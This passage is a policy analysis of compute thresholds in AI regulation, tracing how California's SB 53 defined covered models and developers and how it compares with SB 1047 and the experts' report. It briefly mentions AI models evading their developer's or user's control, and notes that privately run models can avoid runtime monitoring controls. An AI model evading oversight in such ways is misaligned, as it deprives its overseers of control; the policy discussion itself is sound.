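Counting inference compute as well would not solve the problem. Ord notes that the total would depend on how someone uses the model, so the same model could be covered for one customer and not for another. A total across all customers would mostly measure how popular the model is.

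### Counting a distilled model

The experts' last complaint is that new practices such as distillation and training on synthetic data, which a model writes, require complex accounting. A worked example shows why. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, all written by a much larger teacher model. By the usual shortcut, training the student takes

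6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations

The teacher has 1 trillion active parameters. Writing the tokens takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token:

2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 operations

Generating the data therefore takes about eleven times as much compute as training the student. If the teacher was trained on 20 trillion tokens, like the trillion-parameter model in the first section, the student's total depends almost entirely on which compute the law counts.

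| What the count includes | Total operations | Position against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^23 | about 560 times below |
| The above, plus writing the data | 2.2 × 10^24 | about 46 times below |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | about a fifth above |

The student's developer might spend less than $400,000 on the student's training run, while the teacher's training would have cost about $250 million. Leaving the teacher's training out of the student's compute count ignores the main reason the student performs well. Including it would put every student of that teacher above the threshold, even one with too few parameters to do anything dangerous. A developer who buys the teacher's answers from another company may also be unable to find out how much compute the teacher's training used.

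Some evidence suggests that synthetic data greatly improves small models. Erben and colleagues describe a study in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 percent on a test of mathematical reasoning after extra training that used only about 2 percent of its original compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63 percent. Strong performance on the same test, around 80 percent, had previously required about 34 billion parameters. The small models seemed less flexible across subjects than the larger ones, so this is better evidence that specialized models can be trained with little compute than that general models can.

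Researchers have not settled on which training compute to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the first and largest stage, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and was hard to track. A year later, Heim and new co-authors recommended counting all compute that directly updates the final model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had put about 20 percent of R1's training compute into later stages, which Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have expected a year earlier.

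Their rule also covers data made in response to the model's current state, but not ordinary data sets that other developers could reuse. Under this rule, the trillion tokens in the example would probably count if the teacher wrote them in response to the student's mistakes, but probably not if it wrote them in advance. The preamble to the EU's AI Act is broader and lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. Neither rule would bring the student near 10^26, because neither counts the compute used to train the teacher. Accounting rules matter most to developers within a small factor of the threshold.

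### Compute as a first filter

These weaknesses do less harm if crossing the threshold has only mild consequences. Let p be the chance that a model of a certain size is dangerous, H the harm that the law would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the duties for one model. It is worth covering models of that size if

p > c / H

Suppose H is $100 million. Duties that cost $5 million per model are worth imposing only if at least one model in 20 is dangerous, while duties that cost $10,000 per model are worth imposing if at least one in 10,000 is. The real difference is smaller, because a cheap duty will usually prevent less harm than an expensive one, but a crude measure can still be good enough to justify a cheap duty and not an expensive one.

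Heim and Koessler built their proposal on this principle. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions from the start, such as protection against theft, if the developer could drop them once the model proved harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly uses compute as the first filter and gives separate functions to thresholds for ability and risk.

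Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, apply the argument to registration. They say a company wrongly covered by a compute threshold fills in some unnecessary paperwork, and the government still learns more about the most advanced models. They would want much more careful analysis before a law stopped anyone from releasing a model. But they think compute and cost may be the only tenable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

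Hooker, the strongest critic among the Working Group's sources, calls compute thresholds, as governments have implemented them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She notes that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best scores on a public leaderboard roughly doubled in two years, from about 39 to 77 percent. Small models also beat much larger ones, as when Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B.

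This evidence is weaker than it looks because a model's parameter count alone doesn't determine its training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses as much compute as one with 120 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Many of her comparisons also set newer models against older ones. These show that methods improve, which Heim and Koessler accept, but not that compute makes little difference among models of the same age.

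Hooker argues that if nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, nobody can justify a particular threshold. Heim and Koessler draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty, arguing that governments should look closely at any model larger than those they already understand. Their argument seems to make a better case for reporting and testing, which reduce the uncertainty, but Hooker's is better against using size to decide whether a developer may release a model.

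The Working Group cites both papers in support of the filter, which makes their positions sound more alike than they are. Hooker proposes an index that combines several measures of a model. It might track risk better, but somebody would have to take all the measurements, and a filter is useful mainly because it takes little effort to apply. The group also quotes a 2024 comment to a federal agency in which Alondra Nelson and colleagues wrote that "a single threshold metric is inadequate for governance". Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, was among those colleagues, so the quotation adds little independent support.

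Research since the report has mostly refined the same position, and has done more to identify what compute thresholds miss than to find a replacement. Ansari concludes that the thresholds remain a useful "pre-screen" but cannot govern what happens after training. He examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they run, and finds that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products but that none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. His ratings assume that a commercial provider hosts the model. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can avoid many of these controls.

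Training compute might still matter legally even if a law sets no compute threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators applying existing law might treat training compute as a sign of how risky a system is.

### From the draft to the final report

The Working Group became more critical of compute between March and June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues write that they strengthened their critique of thresholds based exclusively on compute and put more emphasis on updating. They also added discussion of algorithmic efficiency, distillation and the difficulty of treating models derived from other models fairly.

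Arnold and Bernardo's comments suggest that the draft already took the same basic position. They praised it for preferring compute, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer's size, and for recognizing that any numerical threshold would need updating. The final report kept both ideas but led with the warning against using compute alone, so the change seems to have been mainly in emphasis.

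Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions on the draft. Of those who discussed compute, some called compute thresholds useful and necessary and others wanted the experts to dismiss them more strongly, but all acknowledged significant flaws. The experts don't say how many took each side or name anyone, so outsiders can't tell whether the critics included companies likely to exceed the threshold. The experts strengthened their critique of thresholds, as the critics wanted, but still allowed for compute as a filter.

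There was much more agreement that thresholds must change over time. Arnold and Bernardo called updating perhaps the most important part of an AI policy and complained that SB 1047's final version allowed only an adjustment for inflation. They overlooked the Government Operations Agency's power to revise the compute thresholds. The final report goes further than that power would have allowed, because the experts want lawmakers to be able to replace compute itself with a better measure without starting again.

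### How far the report supports the veto

The report supports Newsom's general doubt about size, since his experts agree that compute is a limited guide to risk. Their advice also counts against the test in SB 1047, although they don't apply it to the bill. The bill's second condition, high spending, narrowed the test but added no information about what a model could do.

Newsom presented size and "actual risks" as alternatives, while the experts would use size as a filter to find the risks. SB 1047 already did this partly, since it used size to decide who had to test a model and banned release only if an unreasonable risk remained. Its other duties fit the filter idea less well. The yearly audit, for example, would have applied even to a model that tests had shown to be harmless. The bill's first version, which exempted models that a developer could show to be safe, came closer to what the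 experts recommend.

The report offers little on the more specific forecast in Newsom's veto message, which concerned the danger of smaller, specialized models. Its example of an overlooked danger is DeepSeek, a small company with a large general model. The experts observe that different modalities use different amounts of compute, but they don't ask how dangerous a small model for proteins or genomes might be. Their chapter on thresholds mentions the 10^26 figure from Biden's executive order but omits the order's separate threshold for biological models, the best-known attempt to deal with this problem in law. The omission is understandable, since the governor's office had asked them about frontier models, but it means that the analysis Newsom commissioned never tested his forecast.

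The experts take no position on any bill, so they don't say whether SB 1047 would have been better than no law. Their objections to compute are reasons to add other measures and to keep the threshold up to date. A legislator could accept all of these objections and still have voted for the bill, or could cite them as reasons to wait for a better one.

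## How SB 53's definitions changed between draft and law

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the experts finished their report. The bill then only declared the Legislature's intent to pass safeguards for frontier models and to build up the state's own capacity to use AI, and said that both might draw on the Working Group's findings. It had no compute test, revenue test or duties. Presumably Wiener wanted a bill ready to fill in once he knew what Newsom's experts would recommend.

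At the end of February, Wiener added protections for whistleblowers at AI developers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. He added the duties to disclose safety practices on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. Over the next two months, he repeatedly changed which developers and models those duties would cover.

| Version | Compute test | Revenue test | Models the main duties covered |
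|---|---|---|---|
| January, as introduced | None | None | None |
| 8 July | The developer has trained, or begun to train, one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | None | The developer's foundation models of any size, with exceptions |
| 16 July, committee amendments | Same | More than $100 million in the previous calendar year | Same, with narrower exceptions |
| Later in the summer | Same | More than $500 million | Same |
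| 5 September | The model itself took more than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million, including affiliates, for the strictest duties | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| 29 September, signed law | Same | Same | Same |

The 10^26 threshold stayed the same from July onwards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which analyzed the bill that month, noted that the threshold was ten times the European Union's and matched one of those in SB 1047. The experts had not recommended a number, and the committee gave no new reason for using 10^26.

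The definition of a foundation model did not change either. It required broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, so every version excluded a model built only to design proteins. The summer's amendments could therefore affect only the part of Newsom's complaint about "smaller, specialized models" that concerned size.

### How the July text reached smaller models

The 8 July text applied its compute threshold to developers rather than to individual models. Anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model above the threshold was a "large developer". The text required large developers to publish a safety protocol describing how they tested their foundation models for catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they released a new foundation model or substantially modified an old one. They could leave models that posed no material catastrophic risk out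 of the protocol, but had to explain how they decided which models to exclude.

The imaginary AI company whose chatbot took 3 × 10^26 operations to train might also sell a small version trained with 10^25. That is a tenth of the threshold, so the small version would not have triggered the law by itself. Under the July text, the company would still have had to include it in the protocol or justify leaving it out.

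This partly met Newsom's objection, because a company with a very large model can distill it into a capable small one. The July text also came close to the intermediate step that Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested, a model-based trigger with company-wide duties. But it would not have covered small models from developers that had no large one. DeepSeek's R1 and the company's other models with published estimates were all well below the threshold.

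On 16 July, Wiener agreed to committee amendments that changed the exceptions. A developer could now exclude a model only if it was "incapable of" posing a material catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish than that it does not pose one. The developer also had to say which models it had included, but no longer had to publish a report when it released an excluded model. These changes seem sensible, since they required more care in deciding which small models were harmless and less paperwork for those that were.

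### Where the revenue test came from

The July amendments also added the first revenue test. The definition of a large developer now required more than $100 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The committee gave two reasons for adding a second threshold. In its discussion of scope, it reported the experts' view that compute alone is an imperfect basis for coverage and quoted their advice to use it, if at all, as an "initial filter". It wrote that Wiener had agreed to the second threshold "in response to these concerns". In the summary at the start of its analysis, it wrote that the test would avoid overburdening smaller startups. For the $100 million figure, the committee cited a transparency proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. It did not examine whether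 another figure would work better or estimate how many developers the test would exempt.

The startup explanation is much better than the other one, because a revenue test fixes none of the weaknesses the experts found in compute thresholds. If a developer must meet both conditions, the definition still leaves out every dangerous model that the compute test missed, and the revenue test may exempt others.

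Suppose 40 models exceed 10^26 operations and 8 of them are dangerous, while another 5 dangerous models fall below that threshold. A compute test alone misses those 5. If a revenue test then exempts the developers of 10 of the 40 models, including 2 of the dangerous ones, the law misses 7. The revenue test also exempts the developers of 8 harmless models, which is a benefit, but it does not make the law better at identifying dangerous models.

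In the experts' metaphor, a filter is supposed to lead to closer scrutiny, but the July amendments followed the first filter with a second one that sorted developers by revenue.

The committee did not mention that the experts had called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" and had cautioned against customary measures of company size. Annual revenue is one such measure, so the committee in effect used the report's doubts about one measure to justify adding another that the experts favored less.

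### Whether startups needed protecting

Before the July amendments, supporters had argued that the compute test already protected small companies. The bill contained a finding that 10^26 operations captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee in a joint letter that the bill would impose no burden on smaller companies. The amendments removed the finding. It would have been hard to reconcile with a test meant to exempt smaller companies, because it implied that the bill did not cover them anyway.

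The finding was roughly right for 2025. At $3 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $200 million. A developer that spent this much on one model and had less than $100 million in annual revenue would have to rely on investors' money. Such companies exist in AI, but they are not short of funds. A startup that has raised $2 billion and spent a tenth of it on a training run can afford to write a safety protocol, even if its revenue is low.

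The revenue test makes more sense as a safeguard for when computing gets cheaper. If the price fell tenfold, the same training run would cost about $20 million, which many startups could afford. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, which suggests that a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover companies that nobody had in mind in 2025. SB 1047 addressed this with a condition that training cost more than $100 million. A revenue test serves the same purpose using a figure that companies already calculate, although it measures the size of the company rather than the model it is building.

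The experts' report offers some support for this use of revenue. The experts accepted exemptions based on employees or revenue when the purpose is to shield small businesses, and they wanted compute combined with other measures. Their warning about company size mainly concerned using it to decide who is covered. SB 53's compute test already excludes the huge companies in other industries that worried them. DeepSeek was left out because its models were below the compute threshold, regardless of the revenue test.

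So the test is defensible as an exemption for startups, though it narrows the law's coverage. It does not resolve the experts' criticism of compute thresholds.

### From $100 million to $500 million

Later in the summer, Wiener raised the revenue figure to $500 million. The same version of the bill removed a requirement for independent audits, which the July amendments had scheduled to start in 2030.

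Dropping the annual audit weakened the case for exempting some developers. That case depends on how much the duties would cost them, and an audit is probably among the more expensive duties for a young company. Under the July version, a company with $300 million in revenue that had trained a model above the threshold would have had to hire an auditor. After the two changes, it had no audit to pay for and no other duties.

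The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill again on 11 September and listed the higher revenue figure among many changes made "to address opposition concerns". It didn't say who had raised a concern about the figure. The opposition letters it had printed in July predated the revenue test, and the trade groups it quoted in September objected to the bill focusing on large developers at all. No one asks for a higher figure in any passage the committee printed.

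### The September text

The text of 5 September introduced the three terms now in the law. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer has trained or begun training one, and a large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. If affiliates weren't counted, a rich company could have avoided the "large" category by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue.

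The main duties now applied only to frontier models, instead of to all foundation models. The AI company would still have to disclose how it managed the risks of its large chatbot, but it could release the small one without any report. The next table applies each version of the bill to the company's two models and to three other developers. "Strict" means the main disclosure duties in that version of the bill. Those duties changed over the summer.

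| Model and developer | 8 July | 16 July | Later in the summer | 5 September and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 3 × 10^26 operations; revenue $2 billion | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Its small version, 10^25 operations | Strict, unless excluded | Strict, unless excluded | Strict, unless excluded | None |
| Startup's model, 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue $300 million | Strict | Strict | None | Basic |
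| Startup's model, 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue $20 million | Strict | None | None | Basic |
| Laboratory's genome model, 10^24 operations | None | None | None | None |

As the two startups show, the September text expanded the bill in some ways as well as narrowing it. Since mid-July, the bill had placed no duties on a developer above the compute threshold but below the $100 million revenue threshold. Now such a developer had to publish basic facts about each frontier model it released, such as the intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also could not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees for reporting dangers. The committee listed the "less stringent" report for these developers among the ways the bill had narrowed since its July vote. That was accurate for developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which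 had faced the full duties under the July version. For those with less revenue, it was a modest expansion, because the bill's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

This structure is closer to the experts' idea of a filter than the July amendments were. Compute determines who is covered, and revenue determines how much they must do. But this means a startup with an alarming model has lighter duties than a large company with a harmless one. The experts had called test results promising for this kind of policy, and following them more closely would have meant basing the stricter duties partly on what a model could do.

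The exclusion of smaller models was the bigger loss for anyone who shared Newsom's worry, though it has a reasonable defense. Smaller models have usually been less capable than the largest ones, so a company that has carefully tested its large model already knows roughly the worst that the small version can do. This defense is weakest when the company keeps the large model on its own servers and lets anyone download the small one. The company then learns little from testing the large model about what people can do with the small one after removing its safeguards.

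The signed law keeps parts of the broader scope. Its whistleblower provisions still refer to foundation models of any size, so an employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from a small model. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. It keeps a finding from the July text that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need another law. Newsom had made almost the same forecast in his veto message. The July text also ordered the Attorney General to propose a remedy if such a danger appeared, but the September text dropped that order.

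### What opponents asked for and what they got

The most detailed opposition came from the California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology trade groups. Many of the September changes correspond to complaints in their July letter.

| Complaint in July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|
| The bill does not define a frontier model and treats all foundation models alike | Defines a frontier model by compute and limits the main duties to such models |
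| Ordinary software can also "assist in a cyberattack" | Counts only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight |
| Catastrophic harm could come from a "scheme, or course of conduct" | Requires a single incident |
| The bill ignores whether AI adds to the risk from older tools, such as search engines | Excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form |
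| The Attorney General could redefine who is covered | Removes that power |
| The bill focuses on large developers instead of risky models | Keeps the revenue test at $500 million |

The change on cyberattacks affects the type of danger that small models have most clearly shown. Under the July text, helping with an attack counted as a dangerous capability. Under the September text, a model that helps a human hacker do $1 billion of damage would not seem to count on that ground, because a human is directing the attack.

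The trade groups got most of what they wanted, but they lost on their objection to equating size with risk, the one point that might have brought more developers under the law. They had pressed it hard in their July letter, quoting Newsom's sentence about smaller, specialized models and citing DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful model. They argued that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, and they warned Wiener against falling back on training cost, as SB 1047 had.

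Chamber of Progress, another industry association, made a similar argument. It told the committee that the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" would cover harmless systems and miss smaller, riskier ones, and it asked for a test based on capabilities, context and use. The July text had no such threshold, so the association may have been thinking of SB 1047 or an earlier draft of SB 53.

This criticism of a size test was largely correct, and later evidence on cybersecurity has strengthened it. It is a less reliable guide to what the trade groups wanted, because they also asked for less detailed disclosures, a 60-day period to correct violations without penalty, and weaker whistleblower rules. In the July letter, they even complained that the bill failed to separate frontier models from other foundation models, although the lack of that distinction was what brought smaller models under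 the bill. Wiener added the distinction in September, which addressed that complaint but made the problem with the size test worse.

There may have been a commercial motive too. Large companies have little reason to want smaller competitors exempt from rules they must follow themselves, and the July letter warned legislators to avoid "granting competitive advantages". Self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the groups offered no workable alternative. They suggested basing the bill on future national or international benchmarks for model capabilities. The federal government has since kept its own measures secret, so a California law that depended on them might still have no benchmarks to apply.

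In September, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that the amendments had made "meaningful improvements", but they still opposed the bill unless Wiener changed it further. This time they quoted at length the experts' warning about developer-level thresholds, which the committee had left out in July. They described the bill as covering models above 10^26 operations "only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, which overstated their case by ignoring the basic duties for other frontier developers. For the strictest duties, both that description and their use of the report were accurate.

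Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also remained opposed despite the concessions, and the committee listed new opponents since July, including the Consumer Technology Association. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had come out only late the week before.

### The case supporters made

Anthropic was the most notable new supporter between the two hearings. It wrote that SB 53 was right to focus on large companies and exempt smaller ones that were "less likely to develop powerful models". Small companies in general probably are less likely to do so, but the revenue test matters only for those that have already trained a model above 10^26 operations, which shows that they can build large models.

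Anthropic's better argument was about competition. Anthropic and several rivals already published safety policies and reports on their models. Without a law, the company wrote, developers of increasingly powerful models might feel pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. This is a good reason to cover the leading companies even if the law misses others, since the leaders are competing with each other, but it is a weaker reason to exempt a well-funded startup that now competes with them.

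The University of California also supported SB 53, although Fei-Fei Li had worried that SB 1047's thresholds would one day apply to universities. The university stood to benefit from SB 53, which called for hosting CalCompute there if possible.

After the Legislature passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of statements urging Newsom to sign it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Several technology company founders praised the bill for producing better information about risks. None of the statements discussed who would have to comply. Wiener's office listed disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the parts that drew on the experts' recommendations, but not the thresholds. This was a fair account, because the experts had a much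 clearer influence on developers' obligations than on which developers the law covers.

### Newsom's signature

When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, he said it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. His office presented the law as building on the report by the experts he had appointed.

Neither reason addresses Newsom's objection a year earlier that a law on large models could give the public a false sense of security. That objection applies to SB 53 as much as to SB 1047. For the strictest duties, SB 53 used the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and replaced the condition on training costs with one on company revenue. The final text also no longer applied those duties to the smaller models that the July text would have covered.

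The duties changed far more than the thresholds. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on risky releases, its yearly audits and its shutdown requirement. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices, follow them and report serious incidents, with penalties of at most $1 million per violation. This is consistent with Newsom having cared more in 2024 about the burden on developers than about the gap in coverage. He may also have changed his mind about the gap after reading the report, which accepted compute as a first filter, or decided that a crude test of who is covered was acceptable in a law with modest duties.

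## What SB 53's definitions cover and leave out

What SB 53 requires of a developer depends on whether its model is a foundation model, whether training took more than 10^26 operations, and whether the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. If a model doesn't meet both of the first two criteria, the developer doesn't have to publish or report anything about it. If the model meets both but the developer doesn't meet the revenue criterion, the developer has lighter duties. Newsom's veto message had warned about "smaller, specialized models", but SB 53 excludes specialized models through its definition of a foundation model and small ones through its compute threshold.

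### The three tests

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not bring in a model that only designs proteins. SB 53 would leave out ESM3 even if the threshold were 10^23 operations, the old federal figure for biological models.

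The 10^26 threshold applies to a running total of operations, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning before release. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the developer later uses another 10^25 operations on an updated version, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and the updated version is a frontier model.

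To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on such a model. This condition protects companies that build on other people's models. A startup that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more does not qualify. This is sensible for most startups, but the startup would not have to file a report even if it fine-tuned the model to write malware.

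The revenue test divides frontier developers into two tiers. Because it looks at the previous calendar year, it lags behind fast-growing companies. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $1.5 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 2028. These are the main duties in each tier:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
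|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Release of a frontier model | Publish basic facts, such as languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summarize risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
| Internal use of frontier models | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
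| Public statements | Do not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk | Do not mislead anyone about compliance with the framework |
| Safety staff | Do not silence or punish those who report certain dangers | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Summaries of the law sometimes confuse the requirements for all frontier developers with those for large ones. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says all frontier developers must summarize their risk assessments, but the enacted text requires this only of large frontier developers.

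Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Because the definition covers only frontier models, a risk from a smaller model doesn't legally count as catastrophic, however serious it is.

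### Five invented models

| Model and developer | Foundation model? | Over 10^26? | Over $500 million? | Duties to publish and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| General model, 3 × 10^26 operations; revenue $50 million | Yes | Yes | No | Basic |
| Protein model, 5 × 10^24 operations | No | No | Irrelevant | None |
| Small general model, 10^24 operations, distilled by a large frontier developer | Yes | No | Yes | None for this model |
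| Genome model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Arguable | Yes | Depends on the developer | All, basic or none |

The company with $2 billion in revenue is the kind the Legislature had in mind.

The company with $50 million in revenue has lighter duties even though its model is larger. At the chip prices used earlier, its training run would have cost about $625 million, more than twelve times its annual revenue. The company has to tell the public which languages the model supports, but not whether it has tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons or what it found.

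The protein model fails the first two tests, so SB 53 would require nothing of its developer, even if the model turned out to be good at redesigning toxins. This would be true whether the developer was a university laboratory or a pharmaceutical company with $50 billion in revenue.

Two small models with the same abilities could fall on opposite sides of SB 53's compute threshold, depending on how the developer made them. If the developer trains a new small model from scratch on a large model's answers, the natural reading is that the compute count starts again from zero. Neither distillation nor synthetic data appears in the text. If the developer instead cuts parameters out of the large model and trains what remains, it has modified "a preceding foundation model", and the original training run seems to count. The developer would then have to report on the small model.

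The hardest case is the genome model, which exceeds the compute threshold. Training it would take about 90 times as much compute as Evo 2 did and cost roughly $400 million. Nobody is known to have built such a model, but a drug company could afford to.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether a model trained on DNA is a foundation model. The state would argue that the training data is broad, since it might include genomes from every branch of life, and that users could adapt the model to many tasks, such as predicting which mutations cause disease, designing enzymes and tracing how species are related. The developer would reply that the law requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output", and this one produces only strings of DNA letters. The word "designed" also helps the developer, because it makes the developer's purpose matter as well as what the model can do.

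The developer's argument seems stronger. The definition requires all three conditions, and a model that can produce only one kind of output does not seem general. But the law defines neither "broad" nor "generality", so a court might disagree. The developer's case would be much weaker if it added enough ordinary text to the training data for the model to hold a conversation. The two models might be equally useful to someone designing a pathogen, but only the one that can also chat would clearly be covered.

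### What the law does about smaller models

The drafters knew about part of this gap. In finding (k), one of the statements of purpose that open the law, the Legislature said it wanted to track the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In finding (n), it echoed Newsom's forecast and accepted that smaller models may one day need another law.

A finding imposes no duties, and this one names no test or official for deciding when that time has come. GLM-5.3, which is probably below the threshold, suggests that it may already have come in cybersecurity. Finding (n) also concerns only foundation models, so the Legislature concedes only half of Newsom's point there. None of the findings mentions specialized models for proteins or genomes.

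SB 53 encourages only frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models. This includes the company that distilled the small model, but not the maker of the protein model, or a company like DeepSeek if all its models are below the threshold.

This part of the law also has a drafting problem, because it defines every type of critical safety incident as involving a frontier model. Read literally, the definition means a smaller model can't have one. The drafters presumably meant similar incidents involving smaller models. A company might still volunteer a report, since the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it would be alerting the state to a failure it could legally have kept private.

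The whistleblower rules cover smaller models too, because they use a separate definition of catastrophic risk, as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. If a safety engineer at the large company has reasonable cause to believe that the distilled model poses a specific and substantial danger, such as helping someone build a chemical weapon, the company can't punish the engineer for telling the Attorney General. The engineer can sue if it does. But SB 53 sets no penalty for releasing the small model, even after the Attorney General knows about it.

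This matters for finding (n), because a later Legislature would need evidence that smaller models had become dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Cuéllar, one of Newsom's three experts, co-wrote it. The law should produce a good deal of evidence about the largest models, but it relies on volunteers and whistleblowers for evidence about smaller ones, so lawmakers will have to learn about those mostly from outside testers such as AISI.

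### Capability thresholds set by developers

For the models it covers, SB 53 addresses capabilities as well as size. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also explain how the developer chooses safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must comply with its framework.

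This resembles the Working Group's idea of compute as a first filter. Size and revenue determine which companies are covered, and tests for dangerous abilities determine what those companies must do about each model. This also avoids part of the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised with test-based triggers. A company can't avoid coverage by declining to test for dangerous abilities, because coverage doesn't depend on the results. It could still have a reason not to test thoroughly, since the safeguards it promised do depend on them.

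But in SB 53, the closer scrutiny that Bommasani and colleagues had in mind comes mainly from the developer, which chooses the tests and decides what counts as a dangerous result. This second stage can't bring in a dangerous model that the first stage missed, and a company whose huge model turns out to be harmless still has to publish its framework and reports.

OpenAI, for example, published its framework in May 2026, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The company undertook to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without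 assigning tiers to any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had put Astra at that framework's highest level for cyberattacks. It said the newer framework explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements. This defense is reasonable for cyberattacks but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess.

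If the allegation is right, OpenAI broke its own rule. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told the reporters that companies are free to choose their rules but then have to follow them. The episode counts somewhat in the law's favor, because outsiders could compare a public promise with what the company did. But little is at stake, since the maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release. A more cautious company could have avoided the dispute by promising less.

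### Criticism of the scope

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". Companies might keep their training runs just below 10^26 operations, or structure their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. It responds that the thresholds are meant to regulate only systems that pose risks to society as a whole, without burdening everyone else.

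That reply explains why the law has a threshold but not why companies wouldn't dodge it. The law's running total of compute prevents a developer from finishing its training after the count stops, and its rule on affiliates makes it hard to hide revenue in another part of a group. Also, only developers near the threshold would be tempted to dodge it. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 6 percent and hardly notice the difference in the model. A company that wanted to match Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would have to give up about four-fifths of its compute, which would make no sense just to avoid a safety report. So the sharp cutoff probably matters little for the leading companies. It could matter more for a company whose efficient methods let it nearly match them with slightly less than 10^26 operations.

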